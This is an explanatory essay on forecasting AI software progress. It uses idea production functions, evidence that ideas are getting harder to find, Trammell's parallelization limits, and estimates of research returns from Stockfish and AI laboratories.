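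Now suppose that effort freezes at its present level. If A is 1 at that moment, θ·E^λ must equal 0.705, because that is the growth rate when A is 1. It stays at 0.705 from then on, so the equation becomes

dA/dt = 0.705 × A^0.5

Moving the A terms to one side and integrating gives 2 × (A^0.5 − 1) = 0.705 × t, or

A = (1 + 0.3525 × t)²

After five years, A is 2.76², or about 7.6. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 41% longer than the last, so the 34-fold gain takes almost 14 years instead of five.

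Effort could also go on growing, only more slowly. The same method gives these results:

| Growth of effort from now on | Software efficiency after five years | Long-run growth of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 34-fold | 102% a year |
| 20% a year | 12-fold | 31% a year |
| 5% a year | 8.6-fold | 7.6% a year |
| None | 7.6-fold | Falls towards zero |

The bend would be hard to see at first. In the year after a complete freeze, software efficiency would rise by 83% instead of 102%. After two years it would be half a doubling behind the old trend, which is within the random variation assumed for a single year in the earlier example of forecast error. A forecaster who tracked only software efficiency might need several years to notice the slowdown, but one who tracked hiring and spending would see the freeze immediately.

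A field's research effort cannot keep growing by 60% a year if people have to do the work. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. A field that began with 1% of the world's research effort and grew by 60% a year would absorb all of it in about 11 years. After that, unless AI supplied the additional effort, the field's effort could grow no faster than the total, and the third row of the table would apply.

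A one-time increase in effort, unlike continued growth, speeds up progress only temporarily. If the laboratory in the example doubled its effort overnight and then went back to growing by 60% a year, progress would immediately run 68% faster. But the laboratory would also use up easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate would drift back to where it was. Software efficiency would end up 2.8 times as high as it would otherwise have been, putting the laboratory permanently about 18 months ahead of its old schedule. A little over half of that gain, counted in doublings, would arrive within two years. In Romer's model, the same doubling of effort would permanently double the growth rate.

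### How much do more researchers help?

Most of these results depend on λ, and there are good reasons to expect it to be below 1. A company can make twice as many cars by duplicating its factories and workers, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because the idea is already known.

Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and it grows as more teams join a field. Suppose a field has 100 promising experiments and each team independently picks one at random. Ten teams will cover about 9.6 different experiments and 20 teams about 18, so doubling the teams almost doubles the output. But 100 teams will cover about 63 experiments and 200 teams only 87, a gain of 37%. Going from 200 to 400 teams adds just 13%. Across these three doublings, λ falls from about 0.93 to 0.45 and then to 0.18. Teams that coordinated would do better, but coordinating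 takes time, and they still couldn't cover more than 100 experiments.

Some work cannot go faster because each step has to wait for the one before it. If an improvement needs four six-week rounds of testing, one after another, it takes 24 weeks however many people are available. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could build advanced AI, similarly argues that money helps most when researchers can try several ways around each obstacle at the same time. It helps much less when problems have to be solved in order, or when each test is slow, such as training that has to happen in real time in the physical world.

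In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined published estimates of λ, which measures how strongly new knowledge responds to the resources put into research. The average was only about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 15%, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by 58%.

The average estimate of 0.2 is much lower than the 0.75 in the worked example, but it isn't a measurement of AI research. The estimates vary a great deal with method, and tend to be higher when researchers measure resources in labour and lower when they include only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. Poor measures of effort can make λ look smaller than it is. Erdil and colleagues give the example of patents, which some economists use to measure research input. If a change in the law leads companies to file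 more patents for the same research, measured input rises but technology does not, so extra effort appears to achieve little. The average is a good reason to doubt that λ is close to 1, but it only weakly supports using 0.2 in a forecast of AI.

Forecasters cannot get the missing number from past trends, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.133, the ratio is still 1.5, and software efficiency still doubles every year when effort grows by 60% a year. But if effort is then frozen, efficiency rises 18-fold in five years instead of 7.6-fold, because with a smaller β, ideas get harder to find more slowly. Suddenly doubling effort speeds up progress by 15% instead of 68%. A forecaster who knows only r can predict where steady growth leads, but not how quickly progress would respond to a hiring freeze or a large influx of AI researchers.

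### Trammell's ceiling

Even a low λ, if constant, gives absurd results when effort is very large. In the worked example, software efficiency takes about 14 months to double when effort is fixed. With about 2.4 million times as much effort, it would double in ten minutes.

The economist Phil Trammell regards this as a flaw in the standard models. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

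Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that divide up research effort, coordinate it and combine the results. The speed of progress depends on the amount of effort available or the amount these tools can usefully handle, whichever is smaller. Once effort reaches the amount the tools can handle, adding more does nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks that in the past the tools usually improved fast enough that research effort was the tighter limit. That could change if AI made research effort grow extremely quickly.

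A company can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, however many chips it has. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion parameters, even if each could take only two values, would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test. A realistic experiment also has steps that depend on earlier steps. Faster chips shorten each experiment, but additional chips only let a laboratory run more experiments side by side.

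In some ways, AI researchers would work together more easily than people do. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training, so replacing people with AI might raise the ceiling a great deal in one step. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

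The long-run outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run. With the exponents from the worked example, steady growth requires useful effort to double two-thirds as often as software efficiency. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

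- If the ceiling doubles at least as often as software efficiency, it keeps up with the AI researchers, and the standard result survives. In this example, progress accelerates.
- If it doubles less often than software efficiency but more than two-thirds as often, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If it doubles exactly two-thirds as often, progress settles at a constant exponential rate. That rate may be higher than before automation, but it does not keep rising.

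If the ceiling rose more slowly still, the equation implies that progress would slow down, much as it does when effort freezes.

Trammell argues convincingly that λ cannot stay constant indefinitely but does not show where the limit lies, and nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. If a forecast has research effort growing severalfold over the next year or two, it may never reach that limit, but a forecast that relies on millions of AI researchers working at once needs an assumption about where it is.

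### Measuring it with AI agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time to work on it. One such problem is training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. The experimenters would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, then test how far better coordination tools could raise that size. This would be hard to do with human researchers, because nobody can rerun the same research programme with ten times the staff.

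If λ is 0.75, ten times as many agents should make progress 5.6 times as fast at first. If λ is 0.2, progress should be only 1.6 times as fast. If the group has reached the ceiling, the extra agents should not speed up progress.

The experimenters would have to separate the effect of λ from that of β, since a larger group also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 0.5, and the smaller group works long enough to raise efficiency by 83%. The larger group's total gain, measured in doublings, would then be only 3.6 times the smaller group's. Anyone who ignored the rising difficulty would conclude that λ was 0.56. Shorter trials reduce this error but leave less time for slow, sequential work, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to measure.

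Even a clean result would apply mainly to small models. A NanoGPT training run is short, so agents can try an idea, see the result and try again many times a day. Experiments on the largest models take much longer, so a group of agents that works well on NanoGPT could spend most of its time there waiting for results.

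## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

If β is above zero, steady progress takes ever more research effort, and a few decades of records should show it. The best-known study of this pattern is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research effort was rising in many industries and companies while each unit of effort achieved less. Charles Jones, who co-wrote it, had objected to Romer's model in 1995. An earlier working paper with the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the calculations for each case.

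### Eighteen times the researchers

The economists use this definition:

research productivity = yearly percentage growth of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers used to improve a technology by 5% a year and it now takes 200 to improve it at the same rate, research productivity has halved. In Romer's model, research productivity is constant.

Records usually show how much companies spent on research but not how many people did the research. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide the spending by the average income of university-educated American men. A budget of $100 million counts as 2,000 researchers when these men earn an average of $50,000, and as 1,000 when they earn $100,000. This method counts spending on equipment as the number of researchers the same money could have hired. It also counts less talented researchers for less, as long as companies pay them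 less.

Moore's law is the clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is continuous growth of about 35% a year. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, but the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving every ten years.

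The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so a large part of its later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. When the economists weighted each company's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, they found only an eightfold increase in research effort. A broader count gave a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold increase, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

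The results for crops also depend on which research is counted. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. If research on pests and weeds is included, effort rose only fivefold and productivity fell 12-fold. For cotton, research productivity rose slightly under the broader count.

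In medicine, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, cancer research had become more productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. Measuring the productivity of AI research over only a few years could therefore be misleading.

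For the whole US economy, the economists measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. This is evidence against the theory that growing product variety keeps research productive, because if new kinds of products had made up for diminishing returns in old ones, research productivity would have held up across the economy. The theory could still be right if all the additional research had gone into improving existing products, but they think this unlikely. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the United States.

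Bloom and colleagues then estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, β is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. The last column below shows 2^β, the factor by which research effort must rise to keep the technology growing at the same percentage rate after it doubles.

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Effort needed after one doubling |
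|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of listed companies | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Corn, including crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times |
| Cotton, including crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | 0.5 times |

Chip research loses productivity faster each year than research in the economy as a whole, even though its β is much smaller. Transistor counts double so often that a slight increase in difficulty per doubling adds up quickly. Demand for better chips was strong enough for companies to keep paying for the research.

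All these values assume that λ is 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues also tried 0.75 and reached the same conclusions. But if λ were 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found, 18 times the research effort should speed up progress only 1.8-fold. Research productivity would then have fallen 1.8-fold instead of 18-fold for chips, and 3.3-fold instead of 41-fold for the US economy. Ideas would still have become harder to find in both cases, but most of the apparent decline would be due to researchers duplicating one another's work.

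### Used-up discoveries and the burden of knowledge

One explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. A new field can then offer more of them. Breakthrough patents, which broke with earlier technology and resembled many later patents, surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell back as those fields matured.

In 2009, the economist Ben Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) proposed another explanation, the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams were growing. Late starts alone would explain little of an 18-fold decline, since someone who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career. Specialization could explain more of the decline, because if each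 person masters a smaller share of what is known, a project that once needed one inventor may need several.

The two explanations have different implications for AI. If the easy discoveries have already been made, AI systems doing research will also be left with the harder ones. But Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI may overcome the limits of individual people by combining wide-ranging knowledge. In that case, a β measured on human research would be too high for research done by AI.

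Research productivity can also fall for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be doing more research to defend their market position. An expanding research sector may also draw in people less suited to the work, which would lower average productivity only temporarily.

### Constant percentages or constant additions

Apart from the medical cases, every result so far measures progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters enormously for chips, because doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each researcher was adding more than 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year in 2014 as in 1971.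 Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that percentages are the wrong benchmark for whole economies. US total factor productivity, set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth in the first year but only 1.2% after 40 years, because the level had almost doubled. On this account, the productivity slowdown that economists have tried to explain results from expressing constant additions as percentages.

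To test the idea, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to productivity from 1947 to 1983 and used each to forecast productivity up to 2019. Both fitted the early data equally well, but the straight line forecast the later years much more accurately, while the exponential curve's forecasts were far too high. In rolling forecasts for 1890 to 2019, the typical error 20 years ahead was 14.5% of average productivity for the additive (straight-line) model and 20.9% for the exponential one. The additive model also did better in all 23 countries in a long-run international dataset. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Is Growth Additive?* using Bayesian methods, even when they started from a low prior probability for the additive model.

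Growth by constant additions is strong evidence against assuming that a national economy will keep growing by a fixed percentage. It also doesn't support the idea that a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. In the idea production function, β would be 1 if a constant number of researchers produced constant additions. But research effort in the United States rose many times over, so each researcher was adding less, and β must have been above 1.

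Philippon also finds that the additions became larger around 1930 in the United States, after electricity spread, and around 1830 in Britain. A forecaster who expects AI to be a technology like electricity could accept additive growth and still predict a large increase, but the past additions do not show when the next such change will come.

For AI software, percentage growth is still the more useful measure, because forecasters count how many doublings remain before a milestone. If software efficiency doubled in the first year and then grew by the same absolute amount every year, the second doubling would take two years, the third would take four, and ten doublings would take 1,023 years in total. Moore's law shows that a single technology can grow exponentially for decades even when the economy does not, as long as research effort keeps growing.

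### Where the slowdown occurs

Before research can produce economic growth, researchers have to find an idea and a company has to turn it into something people buy. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, 2026) examined these two steps separately, using patents as a measure of ideas. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of companies from 1977 to 2021. Real research spending rose about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, much as Bloom and colleagues had found.

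The first step, however, had become more productive. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, although they fell among the publicly traded companies that much of the earlier work had relied on. Within a given company, 10% more research spending was associated with 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s. To account for differences in patent quality, Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis with citations from other companies and with breakthrough patents, and again found no general decline.

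The link from patents to growth had not weakened either. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the first five-year period and 3.7 points faster in the last. The decline was in the growth that companies shared regardless of their patents, which fell after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit less than they used to from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at excluding rivals, but they have not yet tested this. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also find that returns to research in US manufacturing have risen sharply, but that research results become obsolete sooner as competition in technology increases.

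One objection is that companies may patent more readily than they used to. Fort and colleagues answer that many more poor patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth. They also adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of graduates' wages. They consider this more cautious because dividing by wages would remove increases in researchers' skill from the measure of effort.

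A bigger difficulty is that the two groups define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Both patterns can hold if β is between 0 and 1, because ideas per researcher then rise in proportion to A^(1 − β), where A is the stock of ideas, while percentage growth per researcher falls. For example, if the stock of ideas tripled while ideas per researcher rose 1.5-fold, then 3^(1 − β) = 1.5, and β is 0.63. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β above 1, but not against a β above zero.

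Fort and colleagues report that the national stock of patents grew at an increasing percentage rate over the period, which is better evidence for their position. But research spending tripled, and Romer's model with λ = 1 predicts that the growth rate would triple too.

The second step hardly matters for software efficiency, because researchers can measure an improved training method before anyone sells it, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of economic growth. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers could relieve the main constraint on productivity. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that this conclusion doesn't follow if the constraint lies elsewhere. AI might then speed up research considerably but affect the economy much less.

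### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Another line of research uses citations to judge whether new work replaces what came before. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, rests on the idea that once a disruptive paper appears, later researchers cite it and stop citing its predecessors:

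CD index = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its references) ÷ all later works citing the paper, its references or both

If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that every work that cited the paper also cited its predecessors.

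Park, Leahey and Funk counted citations from the first five years after publication. The average disruption index fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than three-quarters for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number grew enormously. This resembles the pattern in the economic data, in which much more effort produces about the same amount of progress.

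In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can cite them, so the paper automatically scores 1. Such entries were more common among older works, and most of the original documents did contain references. A plotting error had hidden these entries from the published charts, but they still counted in the averages.

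Suppose that every properly recorded paper scores zero, that entries without references score one, and that those entries fall from 20% of the database to 2%. The average index would drop from 0.2 to 0.02, a 90% decline, although no paper had become less disruptive. Holst and colleagues also found much the same decline when they randomly shuffled citations, as long as the entries without references stayed in the data.

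*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) describes a separate problem caused by longer reference lists. When a paper has more references and later papers cite more works, a later paper is more likely to cite both that paper and one of its references. This lowers the index even if new work is as original as before.

In a 2025 reply, Park, Leahey and Funk removed the entries without references, used the data and measure that their critics preferred, and still found statistically significant declines for both papers and patents. Their original study had also found that titles shifted over the decades from verbs of making, such as "produce", towards verbs of improving, such as "enhance", which missing references cannot explain. The reply makes it plausible that some decline is real, but the original 90% is no longer a credible estimate of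 its size. Forecasters could not get β from even a reliable figure, because the index includes no measure of research effort.

### What an AI forecaster can use

The economic studies give good reason to expect that AI research will need growing effort to keep up its percentage gains. The pattern appears in fields as different as chips and corn, and it holds even when economists count researchers in very different ways. Fort and colleagues' results weaken the case that research yields fewer ideas, but they are compatible with diminishing percentage returns. A forecaster who sets β to zero therefore assumes that AI will be an exception to the pattern.

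The value of β strongly affects how quickly progress slows. Suppose that a laboratory's research effort stays constant and that its next doubling of software efficiency takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Five doublings would take 6.7 years with the β of 0.2 from chips, 39 years with the 1.1 from company sales, and about 13,700 years with the 3.4 from the US economy. A field's apparent similarity to AI is not a good enough reason for a forecaster to use its β.

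The choice of cases is also a problem. Bloom and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, explain that they looked into many cases and reported only those for which they could match research to its results. They left out the price of light because it had fallen thanks to electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and nobody could assemble a record of all the relevant research. AI software raises the same difficulty, because its progress may draw on better chips, mathematics and university research as well as research at the leading companies.

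Researchers are even harder to count in a young field. Erdil and colleagues explain that a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every year, while the staff of the leading laboratories grows by 60% a year and the wider field by 20%. If λ is 1 and these rates have held steady, the narrow count gives a β of about 0.68 and the broad count about 0.26. If the number of researchers then stopped growing and the next doubling took a year, five doublings would take about 16 years with the narrow count's β and just over seven with the broad count's. More years of data would help only if forecasters also knew which researchers were responsible for the progress.

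## Returns to research in AI itself

The returns to research effort, r, may be different in AI than in chips or corn, so forecasters have tried to estimate r from past progress in software. If AI did all the research and the stock of computers stayed fixed, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

### A worked case from computer chess

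To estimate r, a forecaster needs records of software efficiency and research effort, and a way to fit the equation to both. The best records come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used its history from 2013 to 2024.

They started with playing strength, which chess players measure in Elo points. Stockfish becomes about 99 points stronger when it gets twice as much computing time. A new version that is 99 points stronger on the same computer therefore counts as twice as efficient:

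efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain ÷ 143)

For research effort, they took the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes.

The quickest way to estimate r for Stockfish is to divide the growth rate of its efficiency, 55% a year, by the growth rate of the number of tests, 23% a year, which gives 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 measurements of efficiency instead gives a difficulty exponent β of 0.476 and a parallel-effort exponent λ of 0.392, so r is only 0.825.

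The two answers differ because the shortcut assumes that efficiency is growing at a rate its research effort can sustain. With an r of 0.825, 23% annual growth in the number of tests can sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year, far below the 55% that Stockfish achieved. If the fitted exponents are right, Stockfish's progress was bound to slow down.

The fitted value has its own weaknesses. In 2020 Stockfish's developers began using a small neural network to judge positions, and efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues had to use a statistical model that allows for occasional large jumps, and even in that model jumps of this size are uncommon. They also found that the number of tests helps to predict progress, but a model that includes it predicted the last fifth of the record only slightly better than one that ignores it. Stockfish's developers may also run more tests when they expect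 improvements, in which case progress would drive effort as well as result from it.

The standard error of 0.15 puts the 95% interval for chess at roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above or below 1. Epoch AI still gives this estimate more weight than those from other kinds of software, because the data are much better. But tests use computing as well as developers' time, so the chess estimate measures what more testing achieves, which may differ from what more researchers would achieve with the same computers.

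### Estimates for AI

No field of AI has a record as detailed as Stockfish's. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) had only one average rate of efficiency growth each for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers.

A single growth rate cannot determine three unknown numbers (β, λ and the constant θ), so Ho and Whitfill used a Bayesian method. They started with a very wide range of possible values and gave more weight to those that fit the observed growth. When Erdil and colleagues first used this method, their starting range for r was 0.027 to 37.5, and one observation narrowed it to between 0.8 and 2.4 for computer vision. However, a single observation is not enough to test whether the equation describes the field correctly.

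Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their value for λ averages 1.4 across the three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent. This is reasonable because the ratio depends mainly on the two growth rates, but that dependence also gives their estimates some of the weakness of the shortcut in chess.

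Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared efficiency doubling times in several fields with growth in the number of researchers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their range for r as 1 to 4 and adds a newer estimate of 1.07.

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
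|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | Not listed | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several | Researchers | None | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | Staff at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

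Only the language-model estimate has an interval that lies wholly above 1, and its measure of effort is doubtful because it counts language papers and leaves out work from other fields that language models depend on. For example, the residual connection, a way of passing information around a layer of a neural network, came largely from computer vision.

Tadepalli counts only researchers at the leading companies. Their number grows at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year (2.4-fold) and efficiency at 0.92 (2.5-fold), so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. But research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, a continuous rate of 0.21, which would give an r of 4.4. The true growth rate of research effort is probably between the two, because the leading companies use some outside research but cannot use all of it.

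The staff and efficiency figures also cover different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, when hiring took off after the release of ChatGPT, while half the weight in the efficiency figure comes from studies that go back to 2012. If staff grew more slowly before 2022, the staff growth rate Tadepalli divides by is too high for the earlier years, which makes r too low. The hiring may also have needed several years to have its full effect on efficiency. So although the shortcut gave too high an answer in chess, it could easily give one that is too low here.

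### What counts as software efficiency

Researchers usually measure software efficiency by fixing a level of performance and recording how much less computing later systems need to reach it. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

Other measurements give very different rates. The last column below divides each rate by the same figure for staff growth, Tadepalli's, so r differs only because of the measure of efficiency.

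| What researchers measured | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models, from an index of many benchmarks | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 2.1 |
| Running open language models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 7 months | 1.4 |
| Training language models to a fixed level of performance | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.2 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed level of performance | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.1 |
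| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 8 years | 0.1 |

Chan and colleagues use the first figure as a recent estimate. Tadepalli pools the other four, giving half the weight to the cost of running models.

Running efficiency matters most for automated research because it determines how many copies of an AI researcher a company can run on its computers, but most estimates of r use training efficiency. In image recognition, the two improved at nearly the same rate, with running efficiency doubling every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. For language models, Forethought found a wider gap. Training efficiency doubled every eight months, while the amount of text a dollar buys doubled every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson chose a value between these, about six months, for both.

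Falling prices exaggerate the improvement in software because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. The price of a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. After removing the effect of better hardware, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a remaining price decline of about threefold a year for models that anyone can download, as shown in the second row of the table.

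Even that figure partly reflects larger training budgets rather than better methods. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that performs as well as a large one and costs less to run. According to estimates that Tadepalli cites, using 10 to 100 times as much computing for training cuts the computing needed to run the model about tenfold. The figure is also less reliable than its place in Tadepalli's average suggests, because it comes from a small number of models released over about a year and a half.

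Measures of training efficiency have the opposite fault, because they leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better instructions or access to tools. Forethought reports that one such improvement often raises performance in a particular area as much as using five times the computing power in training would, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times would.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

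The lowest rate in the table is less than a tenth of the others. It comes from another study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli, the innovations they examined made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the training run account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for the rest.

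The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one such change. It saves a great deal of computing in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Suppose a new method makes small runs twice as efficient and large runs ten times as efficient. If a company adopts it while its runs are small and then buys many more chips, its measured efficiency rises fivefold as its runs grow, without any new discovery.

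The low rate therefore does not contradict the higher ones. The full 6,930-fold gain over 11 years is a doubling about every ten months, close to the other estimates for training. The estimates differ in whether they include gains that only large runs can deliver.

A forecast in which computing stops growing needs a measurement of what new methods alone would have contributed at a constant large scale, and nobody has published one. The 2.6-fold figure is too low for a company that stops at today's scale, because a new method that works best in large runs would still deliver its full benefit there. The 6,930-fold figure is too high, because part of the measured gain came from moving older methods to ever larger runs, and that part would end.

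### Computing and research effort grew together

If a laboratory triples its computing and doubles its staff every year and makes steady progress, nobody can tell from its records which increase produced the progress. The same difficulty arises whenever two series rise together. In the US economy, the number of researchers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data only as useful as about three years for estimating λ and β separately. They could estimate both exponents for chess because testing and efficiency moved together much less closely there.

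Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's own growth, and their figures show how much the answer depends on the role of computing. From 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). They put the growth of training efficiency at 1.1 (threefold). If w is the weight of computing in research, then

r = 1.1 ÷ (1.3 × w + 0.85 × (1 − w))

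If computing stays fixed, extra researchers contribute only through labour's share of the work, so the returns to labour alone are (1 − w) × r.

| Weight of computing (w) | r when both inputs grow | Returns to labour with computing fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

All three rows fit the past equally well, but they imply completely different results if a company gained many AI researchers but no more computers for experiments.

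Ho and Whitfill favour a weight of about two-thirds on computing because companies spend roughly that share of their research budgets on it. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries, or 59% on computing. Leaving out staff who do not do research and adjusting for other costs, including pay in company shares, raises the figure to about 75%. In a competitive market, a company should shift money between computing and staff until an extra dollar achieves as much on either, at which point the spending shares equal the weights. Spending shares are a rough guide to the weights in AI because chips are scarce and companies are spending in the hope of future profits.

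With that weight, holding computing fixed cuts each estimate of r to a third of its value. Even the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 1.89 for language models, falls to 0.63. This cut may be too large, because better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would have much the same effect as adding computing.

The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for some missing computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. A value of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra computing, while a value above 1 means that researchers can replace computing fairly easily.

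Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research computing, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted how many experiments the computing could support at the scale of the largest models. Both standard errors are small, so more data of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model by experimenting on small ones.

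Growth in computing can also make r look higher than it is, as Chan and colleagues point out. If some software improvements worked only because training runs kept getting larger, dividing progress by the growth in researchers credits the researchers with gains that also depended on computing. Leaving out research done outside the companies can cause the opposite error, and nobody knows which error is larger. If academic staff and computing grow more slowly than the companies' do, including them would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r.

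### Data and experiments that would help

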